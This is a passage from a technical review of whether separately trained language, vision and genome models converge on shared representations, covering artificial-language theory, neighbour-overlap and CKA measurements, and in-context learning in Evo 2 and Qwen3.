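Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They assume that sentences have a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom, and that languages share only the upper levels.

They tested the idea on artificial languages. A sentence starts as one symbol, which expands into two, each of which expands into two more, until the fourth level has 16 tokens. Every symbol has several possible expansions. Two languages use the same rules near the top but different rules and symbols near the bottom, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper levels.

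For such languages, the best way to predict the next token is known exactly. A predictor works up from the tokens so far to estimate the hidden symbols, then back down to predict the next token. If a network performs these steps in successive layers, its early and late layers should be specific to one language, and its middle layers should represent the shared symbols.

Doshi and colleagues trained one transformer on each of two such languages. The models were most similar in their middle layers, measured by which sentences each model placed close together. The similarity was weaker when the languages shared fewer levels, and it appeared only when there was enough training text to learn the shared levels. The last two results match what Zhou and colleagues found for syntactic distance and amount of text.

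The evidence on which layers are most similar across models is mixed. In the Goldfish models, the rotation works best in the middle layers, as the theory predicts, but CKA is nearly flat across layers. Between Goldfish and Pythia, CKA dips in the middle layers, where it should peak. Conneau and colleagues found the highest CKA in the first few layers. Doshi and colleagues prefer measures based on neighbours, partly because of the problems with CKA that Gröger and colleagues identified. Applying such a measure to the Goldfish models would be a fairer test.

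The theory also makes a new prediction. Because much of a layer's content is carried over from the previous layer, removing whatever can be linearly predicted from the previous layer should expose what two languages share. This prediction held in Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B with English, Romanian and Polish sentences, but in that test a single model processed both languages being compared. Repeating the test on pairs of Goldfish models would show whether the prediction also holds for models trained on separate text.

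The experiments with artificial languages show that a shared abstract hierarchy would be enough to make separately trained transformers agree. They can't show that real languages share such a hierarchy, because the researchers built it into the artificial ones. Under this theory, the task and data explanations from the first section partly overlap, since the hidden levels are a property of the text and a model needs them to predict the text well.

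### One model can keep two copies

Two studies suggest that a single model trained on two languages often stores the same content more than once. If separate models reach similar representations of the same content, one might expect a single model to store it only once.

Howe and Wingate (2026, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*) took ordinary English text and gave the model several copies of the vocabulary. With eight copies, "apple" has eight unrelated token numbers, and each passage uses only one copy. The copies are statistically identical, so a model could in principle learn English once and apply that knowledge to every copy.

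The models mostly failed to find a solution shared across copies of the same word. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach the same error as a model with one copy. More copies also led to a higher final error at six model sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. A shared solution does exist, since the disadvantage disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave all copies of a word the same starting vector, even though the vectors could drift apart during training.

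Adding passages that appeared twice, in two different vocabularies, didn't reliably help either. The models learned to translate these almost perfectly, but with few vocabularies they gained almost nothing elsewhere. At about a billion parameters and eight vocabularies, they benefited only when translations made up half of the training text.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* that how well a model recalls facts in a language other than the one it learned them in depends on the training data. They trained very small transformers (about 2 million parameters) on facts about where and when invented people were born and died, written in two artificial languages. The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

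A model tended to keep the languages apart when the language was easy to recognise and helped predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions more Spanish cities. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities. When Blum and colleagues added facts so that each answer was equally common in both languages, transfer improved, even when no fact appeared in both.

These results are compatible with the agreement between Goldfish models, because a single model could hold two copies of the same layout, one rotated relative to the other. Howe and Wingate tested for sharing using prediction error and the cosine similarity of activations, neither of which would detect a rotated copy. CKA or a Procrustes rotation between the copies would detect it.

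In Doshi and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages, a model trained on two languages without any mixed sentences placed translations in similar neighbourhoods, but a linear probe trained on one language failed on the other. The probe transferred only when some of the model's training sentences switched language partway through, and the amount of training text needed for transfer was inversely proportional to the share of mixed text.

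Convergence between models therefore doesn't guarantee that a safety tool fitted in one language will work in another. A probe or steering vector made from English examples works in another language only if the two languages share directions inside the model, which is a stronger condition than having similarly arranged representations.

### What separate corpora leave in common

The Goldfish comparisons change the training text but keep the transformer architecture, while the comparison of Pythia and Mamba changes the architecture but keeps the text. If either the shared text or the shared architecture could produce a feature alone, that feature would appear in both models in each comparison. Fu and colleagues' number waves show that one feature can have more than one sufficient cause. Ruling out this explanation requires changing both text and architecture at once, for example by comparing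 a Mamba model trained only on German with a transformer trained only on English. This would take little computation at this scale, since Chang and colleagues trained all their models with less than 1/1,900 of the computation used for GPT-3.

The comparisons also cover only whole sentences and a few kinds of fact, so they don't show whether the circle of months or the number waves appear in every language. Researchers could check this with the Goldfish models. An Arabic or Hindi model with the same circle would be good evidence that the circle doesn't depend on particular English documents.

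Historical text would make another useful control. A corpus of English books and newspapers from before 1900 would overlap with the modern web only where websites reproduce old works, and it would contain no model-written text. The Goldfish results suggest that 200 million tokens could be enough. But it would describe a world without computers or passenger aircraft, so a feature missing from a model trained on it could reflect the period rather than the lack of shared documents.

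Openly licensed text is a weaker control because ordinary corpora often include the same sources, such as Wikipedia, government documents and books out of copyright. The comparison would be informative only if the other model's corpus left those sources out.

People write the text in every corpus, whatever its language. People in different countries have similar bodies and senses, and they sort the world into many of the same categories, such as animals, relatives and places. Models trained on their writing could converge because the world has that structure or because people describe it that way, and comparing the Goldfish models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

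## Vision-only networks compared with language models

A network that learns only from pictures helps separate the effects of the world's structure from the effects of people's descriptions of it. It has no training text or tokenizer, so if it arranges photographs the way a language model arranges their captions, shared text or a shared tokenizer can't explain the similarity.

### The hypothesis and its main experiment

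*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase with scale, because a model that has to do more tasks has fewer workable solutions, and because larger models are better at finding the best one.

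Their main experiment used neighbour overlap and worked like this:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run each picture through a vision network and record one summary vector at every layer.
3. Run each caption through a language model and average its token vectors at every layer.
4. For each pair, compare the ten nearest pictures according to the vision network with the ten nearest captions according to the language model.
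5. Repeat this for every combination of layers and keep the highest score.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Their alignment with the vision networks increased roughly linearly with how well they predicted text, and better vision networks aligned more closely with the language models.

The highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with much left to explain. They also report that CKA showed only a very weak trend, and that using the caption's last token instead of the average gave no strong signal. The published trend therefore depends on some choices they made after trying alternatives.

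They offer a mathematical reason to expect agreement, similar to Karkada and colleagues' account of word vectors. Some training objectives push the dot product of two items' vectors towards

f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is how often a and b occur near each other. If every event produced exactly one picture and one caption, pictures and captions would have the same co-occurrence statistics. Both networks would then learn the same dot products, up to a constant, and their centred vectors would differ only by a rotation. Real pictures have many possible captions, and many captions fit more than one picture, so the proof covers an idealised world.

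### Three ways to train a vision network

Vision networks differ in how much human language goes into their training.

| What the network learns from | Examples | How language gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures alone | DINOv2, DINOv3, masked autoencoders | Only through people's choice of pictures |
| Pictures with category labels | Classifiers trained on ImageNet | People choose the categories and name them |
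| Pictures with captions | CLIP, SigLIP 2 | Training matches each picture to its caption |

Masked autoencoders and Meta's DINOv2 learn from images through tasks that use no text. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, while DINOv2 learns largely by giving similar outputs for different views of the same image.

Category labels contain no sentences, but they train the network on distinctions that people have names for. For example, it learns to group photographs of a beagle taken from different angles and to separate beagles from basset hounds. A language model learns the same distinctions from text, so a match between the two models could come from these shared categories.

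CLIP is the least suitable control because its training brings the vector for a picture close to the vector for its caption, which is the agreement the experiment is meant to test. As expected, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's image network agreed with language models more than the others did. Its agreement fell after further training on ImageNet categories, so training on labels doesn't always bring a network closer to language models.

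Only vision networks trained without language supervision can show that agreement with language models arises without it. DINOv2, one such network, was part of the original experiment, and the later studies rely on it heavily.

### How large is 0.16?

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, measured the overlap between networks of the same kind, to provide a reference point for the score of 0.16. All the scores below use ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

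| Pair | Captions | Neighbour overlap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest vision-language score in the original experiment | Wikipedia | 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 0.143 | Herbst and colleagues |
| DINOv2 or DINOv3 and a text-embedding model | COCO or DOCCI | above 0.3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two language models | Wikipedia | about 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |
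| Two vision networks | none needed | up to 0.54 | Herbst and colleagues |

COCO and DOCCI are collections of photographs with captions that people wrote to describe them. With those captions, the overlap between vision-only networks and language models is more than half of what two networks of the same kind reach, compared with closer to a quarter with Wikipedia captions. The text therefore accounts for much of the apparent weakness in the original experiment.

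Wikipedia captions often describe little of what a picture looks like. In one collection of about 2.5 million pictures, the most common captions were "coat of arms" (2,716 uses) and "Town hall" (2,361). A language model given only the caption "Town hall" can't arrange town halls by appearance.

Herbst and colleagues also found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 agreed more with separate text-embedding models than CLIP's image half agreed with its own text half. This is consistent with the earlier result for CLIP, because Huh and colleagues paired its image half with large language models. CLIP's text half is much smaller than those models and accepts at most 77 tokens, so it may represent captions less well. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which was also trained on paired pictures and text, scored higher than any pair of separately trained models.

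### More candidates, fewer shared neighbours

With only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only one car, for example, both networks might match a photograph of that car to a lorry. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but drew the neighbours from much larger collections, of up to 15 million pictures.

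As the collection grew, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when the comparison always used the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose two networks sort 1,000 pictures into the same 100 categories of ten, but arrange the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. In both networks, a picture's ten nearest neighbours include all nine others in its category, so the overlap is at least 0.9. With a million pictures in the same 100 categories, each category has 10,000 pictures, and a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one network are unrelated to its ten nearest in the other, except that all come from the same category. The overlap is then about 0.001.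 If the comparison uses the nearest 10,000 neighbours instead, the overlap is close to 1.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 measures agreement on broad categories, and that the fine arrangement differs between models. The real overlap fell less steeply than in the example, and at 0.008 it is still about 12,000 times what chance would give among 15 million pictures. (They give the multiple as about 800, which fits one million pictures.) The models may therefore agree on some finer distinctions, though most of the remaining matches in the examples they show are near-duplicate pictures.

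As the collection grew from 1,024 to a million pictures, the single-neighbour overlap between vision and language fell about fiftyfold, while the overlap for two vision networks or two language models fell by at most half. The larger collection alone therefore doesn't explain the fall between vision and language. The pattern was the same when DINOv2 was replaced with CLIP or with Pixio, which like DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, and when the language models came from other families.

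Poor captions don't fully explain the fall in overlap either. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write a description of about 500 words for each of a million pictures. The overlap was higher with these descriptions but still declined as the collection grew.

Another of their tests shows a fault in the nearest-neighbour overlap measure. They took captions with 12 generated pictures each and added the pictures one at a time. The overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012 because the vision network's nearest neighbours were now pictures made from the same caption, while the language model's were captions about something else. CKA hardly changed. The drop in this test does not mean that the two networks had become less alike.

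### Do better language models still agree more?

The original hypothesis is about both how closely networks agree and whether they agree more as they improve. If networks are converging on a model of reality, better ones should match each other more closely.

Gröger and colleagues checked this for 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures and the calibration described earlier. After calibration, the correlation with language-model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but that little evidence shows they converge on the overall layout.

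This result is about the trend, but the level of global agreement can still be high. When Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on the same 1,024 pictures, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as Gemini's captions got longer. Gröger and colleagues used the original Wikipedia captions, which gave lower scores than any of Gemini's and so limited how much agreement they could find.

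Their 12 language models are also fairly old. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to 19 models from the original study, relating each model's benchmark score to its neighbour overlap with DINOv2. They then used R² to measure how well the line predicted the overlap for 36 newer models. R² is below zero when the line does worse than guessing the newer models' average overlap every time.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for newer models |
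|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, the newer models score higher than the older ones but don't agree more with DINOv2. The two positive results did not hold in a separate comparison limited to recent models without chat or reasoning training, where R² was negative on all six benchmarks.

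Herbst and colleagues found that the trend holds if the captions are good. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, again using 1,024 pictures at a time. The correlation between MMLU score and neighbour overlap was 0.26 with short machine-written captions from the CC3M collection, 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with the long human-written captions in DOCCI. Length wasn't the main reason for DOCCI's higher correlation, since shortening its captions to a tenth of their length only lowered the correlation to 0.59. With DOCCI, overlap had a correlation of 0.73 with ARC Challenge scores and no significant correlation with GSM8K scores.

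The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions imply. Performance can correlate positively across 21 models and still plateau among the best of them, because weak older models such as BLOOMZ can account for much of the correlation. Koepke and colleagues applied a stricter test by checking whether the newest models follow the trend seen in older models. Neither study found a clear trend for arithmetic.

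Some of the disagreement is only about wording. Gröger and colleagues treat a fall to 0.45 as the collapse of a trend, while Herbst and colleagues describe correlations of 0.26 and 0.46 as weak to moderate.

Captions probably account for part of the remaining difference, but DOCCI's photographs are different too. A cleaner test would keep the Wikipedia pictures, replace their captions with detailed descriptions, and repeat the comparison with all 55 language models. If the plateau disappeared, the original captions would be its cause.

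### Agreement on neighbours, disagreement on distances

Gröger and colleagues also found that vision and language models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this finding changes how to interpret the contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, so a gap between their scores could come from either difference.

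You and colleagues separated the two with a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they drew a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the items. A tree of n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After calibration, this score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. They conclude that the shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

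The tree is a less independent test of global structure than it seems, because at least half of its links join an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree always includes each item's nearest-neighbour link, and at most two items can share one. Agreement on these links alone would raise the score.

You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link counts for

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

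where D_X and D_Y are its rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Agreement weakened and the trend flattened as τ decreased, for neighbours and for trees. The settings they illustrate become strict very quickly:

| Difference between the two lengths | τ = 1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the middle setting, a link whose lengths differ by only 1% loses almost two thirds of its value. Two vision networks compared with each other might also score poorly at that setting, so their score is needed to tell how much of the decline is specific to comparing vision with language.

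Koepke and colleagues used a less demanding measure, representational similarity analysis, which compares only the ranking of distances. They applied it to 1,000 ImageNet photo categories, with descriptions written by Gemini. Two vision networks compared with each other scored 0.82 to 0.95. A vision network compared with a language model reached only 51 to 58% of that level, whereas the equivalent figure for CKA was 83 to 92%. Longer descriptions stopped raising the vision-language scores somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

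The agreement was concentrated in a few broad directions. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the score was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions and 0.55 with all of them. Herbst and colleagues found that neighbour overlap needs about 100 dimensions and collapses under stronger compression. Both results can be right, because three directions may be enough to separate animals from vehicles but not to identify a picture's ten nearest neighbours.

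Koepke and colleagues say that vision and language diverge most in fine detail, but some of their results do not support this. Within single ImageNet categories, the similarity score between vision and language was 77 to 85% of the score between two vision networks. Between category averages, vision and language scored 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. Relative to the vision networks, vision and language therefore matched about as well in the fine arrangement within categories as in the broad arrangement between them.

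They attribute the remaining gap to a difference in organisation, since longer descriptions don't close it and language models agree closely with each other about the same descriptions. But two language models can agree about a text that omits most of what is in the picture. Which details a description includes also depends on Gemini, which was itself trained on pictures and text. Missing information may therefore explain more of the gap than they allow.

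### Rotating a word into an image classifier

All these studies compare activations, so they don't show whether the shared arrangement affects what the networks do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the directions that change a network's output. For each word t, they calculate

v_t = Jᵀ u_t

where u_t is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and J describes how a small change at an earlier layer affects the final layer, averaged over many inputs. The result, v_t, is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the score for that word. In an image classifier, the same calculation gives a direction for each category.

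The first comparison covered 23 language models from five families. Late in the network, the layouts of these directions had an average CKA of 0.78, corrected for the score's chance baseline. The output vectors u_t alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the layers in between. A rotation fitted on some words also worked on others. For steering one language model with another's vector, the rotation was 92% as effective as the best linear map, which can also stretch the vectors.

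The comparison with vision used 19 networks trained to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories without any text. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the names of 582 to 588 categories and tested it on 120 others. They excluded close relatives of the test categories from the fitting, so the rotation couldn't succeed just because it had been fitted on a near-identical category. Adding a language model's rotated vector for a test category raised that category's score above almost all others. Vectors from the classifiers could also steer a language model's choice of words.

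This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the transferred vector has the predicted effect on the output. It supports the idea that the two kinds of network have arrangements related by approximately a rotation, at least for the directions that promote named categories. The result is also compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that fine structure differs, because a rotation can map the direction for "elephant" from one network to another without matching the differences between two photographs of elephants.

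The classifiers are not a pixels-only control, however, because people chose their categories. Each label names a single category and doesn't encode that a leopard is more like a jaguar than like a bus, so the network probably learns such similarities mostly from the pictures. But the labels determine which distinctions the network has to make, and they tie every output to an English name.

In a more striking example, Murphy and Brostow rotated the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for "elephant" and "dog" and added it to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B, which then reported an elephant in a photograph of a dog. This is weaker evidence of independent convergence, because Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text. Their steering of the image generator SDXL is also weaker evidence, because SDXL takes its instructions through CLIP's text networks.

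A version with DINOv2 would be more informative. DINOv2 has no category outputs, so researchers would have to train a simple classifier on top of the frozen network. Human labels would then affect only the classifier, and the network itself would still have learned from pictures alone.

### What people and transformers add

Networks trained only on pixels still learn from pictures that people took and selected. Photographers choose subjects that interest them, usually place them near the centre, and keep the pictures that turned out well. Developers then choose among those pictures. DINOv2's developers, for example, gathered many of its training images by searching for ones that resembled images in existing collections, including ImageNet. Human categories can therefore influence a network trained without labels.

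The test pictures have the same problem, since each comes with a caption written by a person or a model. A caption for a photograph of a dog on a lawn mentions the dog and perhaps the lawn, but rarely the texture of the soil. Choosing pictures that people can easily describe favours agreement between vision and language. Footage from fixed cameras would be a useful alternative for training, because nobody would have framed each picture around an object.

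Shared architecture is easier to test, but these studies hardly test it. Huh and colleagues used only vision transformers in their comparison of vision with language. These models cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model families. The vision networks that Koepke, Herbst and Murphy and their co-authors compared with language models are also transformers, as are the language models.

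Huh and colleagues include convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture instead of using attention, only when they compare vision networks with each other. Of the 78 networks compared, 61 are ResNets, a convolutional design, and 17 are transformers. Networks that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. But 49 of the ResNets are small models, many trained on artificial images, while the transformers include very large ones. The best networks were probably mostly transformers, so their similarity could partly reflect their shared architecture.

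One of Huh and colleagues' experiments used no neural network for vision. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, and used the counts to place the colours in a three-dimensional space. The layout looked much like one from a language model's vectors for colour words, and like a standard map of how people perceive colour. This suggests that image statistics can be enough to produce it. But neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour, so the counts were almost certain to put similar colours together.

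A direct test of architecture would compare a ResNet trained on unlabelled pictures with Mamba, because neither uses attention and they share no training text. Huh and colleagues' collection already includes ResNets of this kind, and the original experiment needs only 1,024 captioned pictures. If this pair agreed about as well as two transformers of similar quality, attention would be unlikely to explain the agreement. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the available ResNets are much weaker than DINOv2.

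### How much of a language model can pictures test?

The evidence supports a limited convergence claim. Networks trained only on images and networks trained on text place many of the same pictured things near each other, far more often than chance. They agree most on broad categories and less on finer distinctions or exact distances. Since DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without captions or labels, this agreement doesn't require language supervision in the vision network.

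The shared part seems to occupy a small region of the language model. The roughly 100 dimensions that preserve neighbour overlap are about 2 to 7% of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the language models Herbst and colleagues tested. A language model and a vision network can therefore get these scores while most of the language model's dimensions play no part in the match. The percentage doesn't measure the share of the model's features that converge, because captions for 1,024 pictures use only some of what a model can represent.

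Averaging a caption's tokens into one vector also discards most of what is specific to language, including most information about word order and how one token affects the next. The method therefore can't reveal an induction circuit, which depends on token order. Refusal and the last digits of numbers have no obvious counterpart in a photograph, so similar representations of pictured objects give little reason to expect a differently built system to represent them.

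Researchers could look for some of the structures from earlier sections in vision-only networks. For example, they could take photographs with known dates from one region, average DINOv2's vectors for each month, and check whether the twelve averages form a circle in calendar order. They could test for maps in a similar way, using photographs with known locations. Finding the circle would show that the seasons can produce it through pictures as well as through text, although people would still have chosen what to photograph each month.

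## In-context learning and shared representations in genome and molecule models

Unlike photographs, the genomes of living things were not made by people. A genome is a long sequence of the nucleotides A, C, G and T, and a network can learn to predict the next nucleotide much like a language model predicts the next token. If that network develops an ability that language models also have, the ability doesn't require human language.

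In-context learning is a good test case for convergence claims because it appears in language models without anyone training for it, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to special properties of language. For example, sentences in a document often follow the same pattern, and a word that is rare overall can appear many times in one document. Others attribute it to large-scale prediction itself, and expect it in any big model of richly patterned sequences. Earlier genome models couldn't settle the question because most were small, and two that showed something similar, HyenaDNA and Bio-xLSTM, did so only after training designed to produce it.

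### One hundred rules in two alphabets

In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), Breslow, Mishra and colleagues compared Evo 2, a family of genome models, with Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models. None of the models they tested had chat training, and the largest in each family took similar amounts of computation to train.

The test has 100 rules, each turning one string of eight bits into another. Some rules are a single step, such as reversing the string, and others combine two steps. Each prompt contains 1 to 128 examples of one rule, followed by a new string, and the model has to write the correct eight symbols.

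Both model families receive the same kind of problem, written in different symbols. For each prompt, Breslow and colleagues chose two random digits (for Qwen3) or two random nucleotides (for Evo 2) to stand for 0 and 1, and another symbol to separate the examples. Nothing marks where an input ends and its output begins.

Suppose the rule is to flip every bit. The examples are 01100010 → 10011101 and 11010100 → 00101011, and the new string is 00011011.

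| | For Qwen3 | For Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols for 0, 1 and the separator | 3, 8, 5 | T, G, A |
| Prompt | 388333838338883858838383333838388533388388 | TGGTTTGTGTTGGGTGAGGTGTGTTTTGTGTGGATTTGGTGG |
| Right answer | 88833833 | GGGTTGTT |

Accuracy rose with the number of examples in every model. The table shows the percentage of right answers, with standard errors of about 2 to 4 points.

| Model | 1 example | 8 | 32 | 128 |
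|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
| Evo 2 1B | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2 7B | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo 2 40B | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |

Breslow and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the number of examples, n, adds about the same number of points:

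accuracy ≈ a + b log₂(n)

Fitting this line to the published accuracies gives b = 3.8 for the largest Evo 2 and 3.1 for the largest Qwen3, with a close to 12 for both. The fit is rough. The largest Evo 2 gained half a point from the first doubling and 6.6 from the last, so its curve bends upwards.

At similar sizes, Evo 2 gains more than Qwen3 from extra examples. Qwen3 gains more from scale, with b rising from 1.1 in the smallest model to 3.1 in the largest. Evo 2 improves between 1 and 7 billion parameters and then hardly at all. Parameter count may not explain that improvement, because the three Evo 2 sizes were also trained on different amounts of data (1, 2.4 and 9.3 trillion tokens).

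### Could the models just be looking up similar examples?

A model could get some answers right without inferring any rule, by guessing the output that occurs most often in the prompt. Breslow and colleagues use this guess as a baseline. Of the 100 rules they list, 29 have at most two possible outputs, so the baseline should be right about 19% of the time, regardless of the number of examples. Every model does worse than the baseline with one example but better with 128, and the improvement over the baseline at 128 is statistically significant for all but the smallest Qwen3.

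A lookup strategy that also ignores the rule would do much better. It finds the examples whose inputs differ from the new string by one bit and copies their most common output. There are only 256 possible strings, so a prompt with 128 examples contains about four of the eight that differ by one bit. If the rule ignores half the bits, about half of those four have the right output. By a rough calculation over all 100 rules, this lookup would score about 19% with one example and 45% with 128. The largest Evo 2 model's score rises similarly, from 15% to 41%, so a rising average doesn't by itself show that a model has inferred a rule.

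Results on individual rules are more informative. The lookup column is again a rough calculation.

| Rule, with 128 examples | Evo 2 40B | Qwen3 14B | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Flip every bit | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotate left by one place, then flip every bit | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Flip every bit, then set the first half to 0 | 87.5% | 25% | 78% |
| Fill the string with its last bit, then shift right | 50% | 100% | 98% |

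Under the first three rules, each input has a different output, so the right answer never appears among the examples' outputs and lookup always fails. Evo 2 succeeds on two of these rules in five out of eight trials, whereas a random string would be right once in 256. This is good evidence that Evo 2 infers at least some rules.

Qwen3 did better on simple shifts and on some rules that depend on the whole string, such as whether it contains more zeros or ones. Each rule had only eight trials, so small differences are weak evidence.

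The comparison doesn't show that Evo 2 is better at in-context learning in general. Qwen3 easily learns to copy the input when the prompt formats the examples with arrows and line breaks. It also improves sharply when the prompt uses 0 and 1, probably because it saw bit strings in training. The comparison's prompts may favor Evo 2, since long strings made of a few symbols look more like DNA than like ordinary text. Breslow and colleagues present their result as proof that Evo 2 can learn in context, and don't rank the two model families.

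### A test with real DNA

Breslow and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 could recognise human promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start copying genes. Each example was a sequence of 251 nucleotides followed by a label also written in nucleotides. The labels' meanings changed from trial to trial, so the model had to infer them from the prompt.

Accuracy was 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the labels of the 16 examples lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 50.2%, so the improvement depends on the sequences having the correct labels, not just on having more DNA in the prompt.

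So in-context learning doesn't require human language, but it could require some of the properties of language that researchers credit for it, and genomes may have those properties too. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* notes that genes with related functions cluster on the genomes of bacteria and archaea, and uses this to prompt an earlier Evo model with a gene's surroundings. A genome with many similar groups of genes could teach a model to continue patterns, much as parallel sentences might. Breslow and colleagues accept that both sides of the dispute could be partly right. Training one model on normal DNA and another on DNA with its repeated patterns broken up would help to separate the two sides' explanations, as scrambling the numbers in training text did for last digits.

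### How much attention Evo 2 contains

Evo 2 also differs from Qwen3 in architecture. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, describe its design, StripedHyena 2, in which most layers use convolutions. Such a layer makes three vectors at each position t, called q, k and v, and combines them as

y_t = q_t ∘ Σ h_(t−s) ∘ k_s ∘ v_s, summed over positions s up to t

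before a final matrix multiplication. The filter h determines how much an earlier position contributes and, unlike an attention weight, depends only on how far back that position is. The convolutional layer can still respond to content, because q and k switch parts of the signal on or off. Evo 2 uses filters of three lengths: a few nucleotides, about a hundred, and the whole sequence.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 has 32 layers, five of which are attention layers, so it is a good control for training data but a poor one for attention. A transformer's induction circuit needs only two attention heads, and Bick and colleagues found that a few heads did much of the retrieval in another hybrid, Zamba2. Ku and colleagues attribute long-range recall to attention and local recall to the short convolutions. Breslow and colleagues are right that in-context learning doesn't require a pure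 transformer, but Evo 2 can't show whether it requires attention.

A DNA model without attention would be a better control for attention. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes models that could serve as this control. The researchers trained billion-parameter transformers and Evo 2-style models with zero to four attention layers on the same DNA, with three copies of each of the two main types. Each run covered about 570 billion nucleotides, a little over half of what the smallest Evo 2 saw. If the version with no attention could learn the bit-string rules, neither attention nor human language would be necessary for learning them. The training conditions weren't perfectly matched, because the transformers became unstable and the researchers had to cut those models' learning rate to a tenth.

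A low score from a DNA transformer would be hard to interpret, because transformers seem to model DNA less well than hybrid models do. Ku and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens of DNA and measured their perplexity, where lower is better and guessing evenly among the four nucleotides gives 4. The all-attention model reached 3.09 and the best hybrid reached 2.83.

The reverse combination, a language model without attention, also exists. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which introduced the convolutional design that Evo 2 builds on, reports that an attention-free version matched GPT-style models of similar size on English text.

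### The same curve doesn't show the same circuit

Two models can improve at the same rate while doing different things internally, as the lookup strategy shows. Breslow and colleagues didn't examine Evo 2's activations, and they say their results don't favor any of several accounts of how in-context learning works. One is that models use induction circuits. Another is that the layers carry out something like gradient descent, adjusting a temporary rule to fit the examples.

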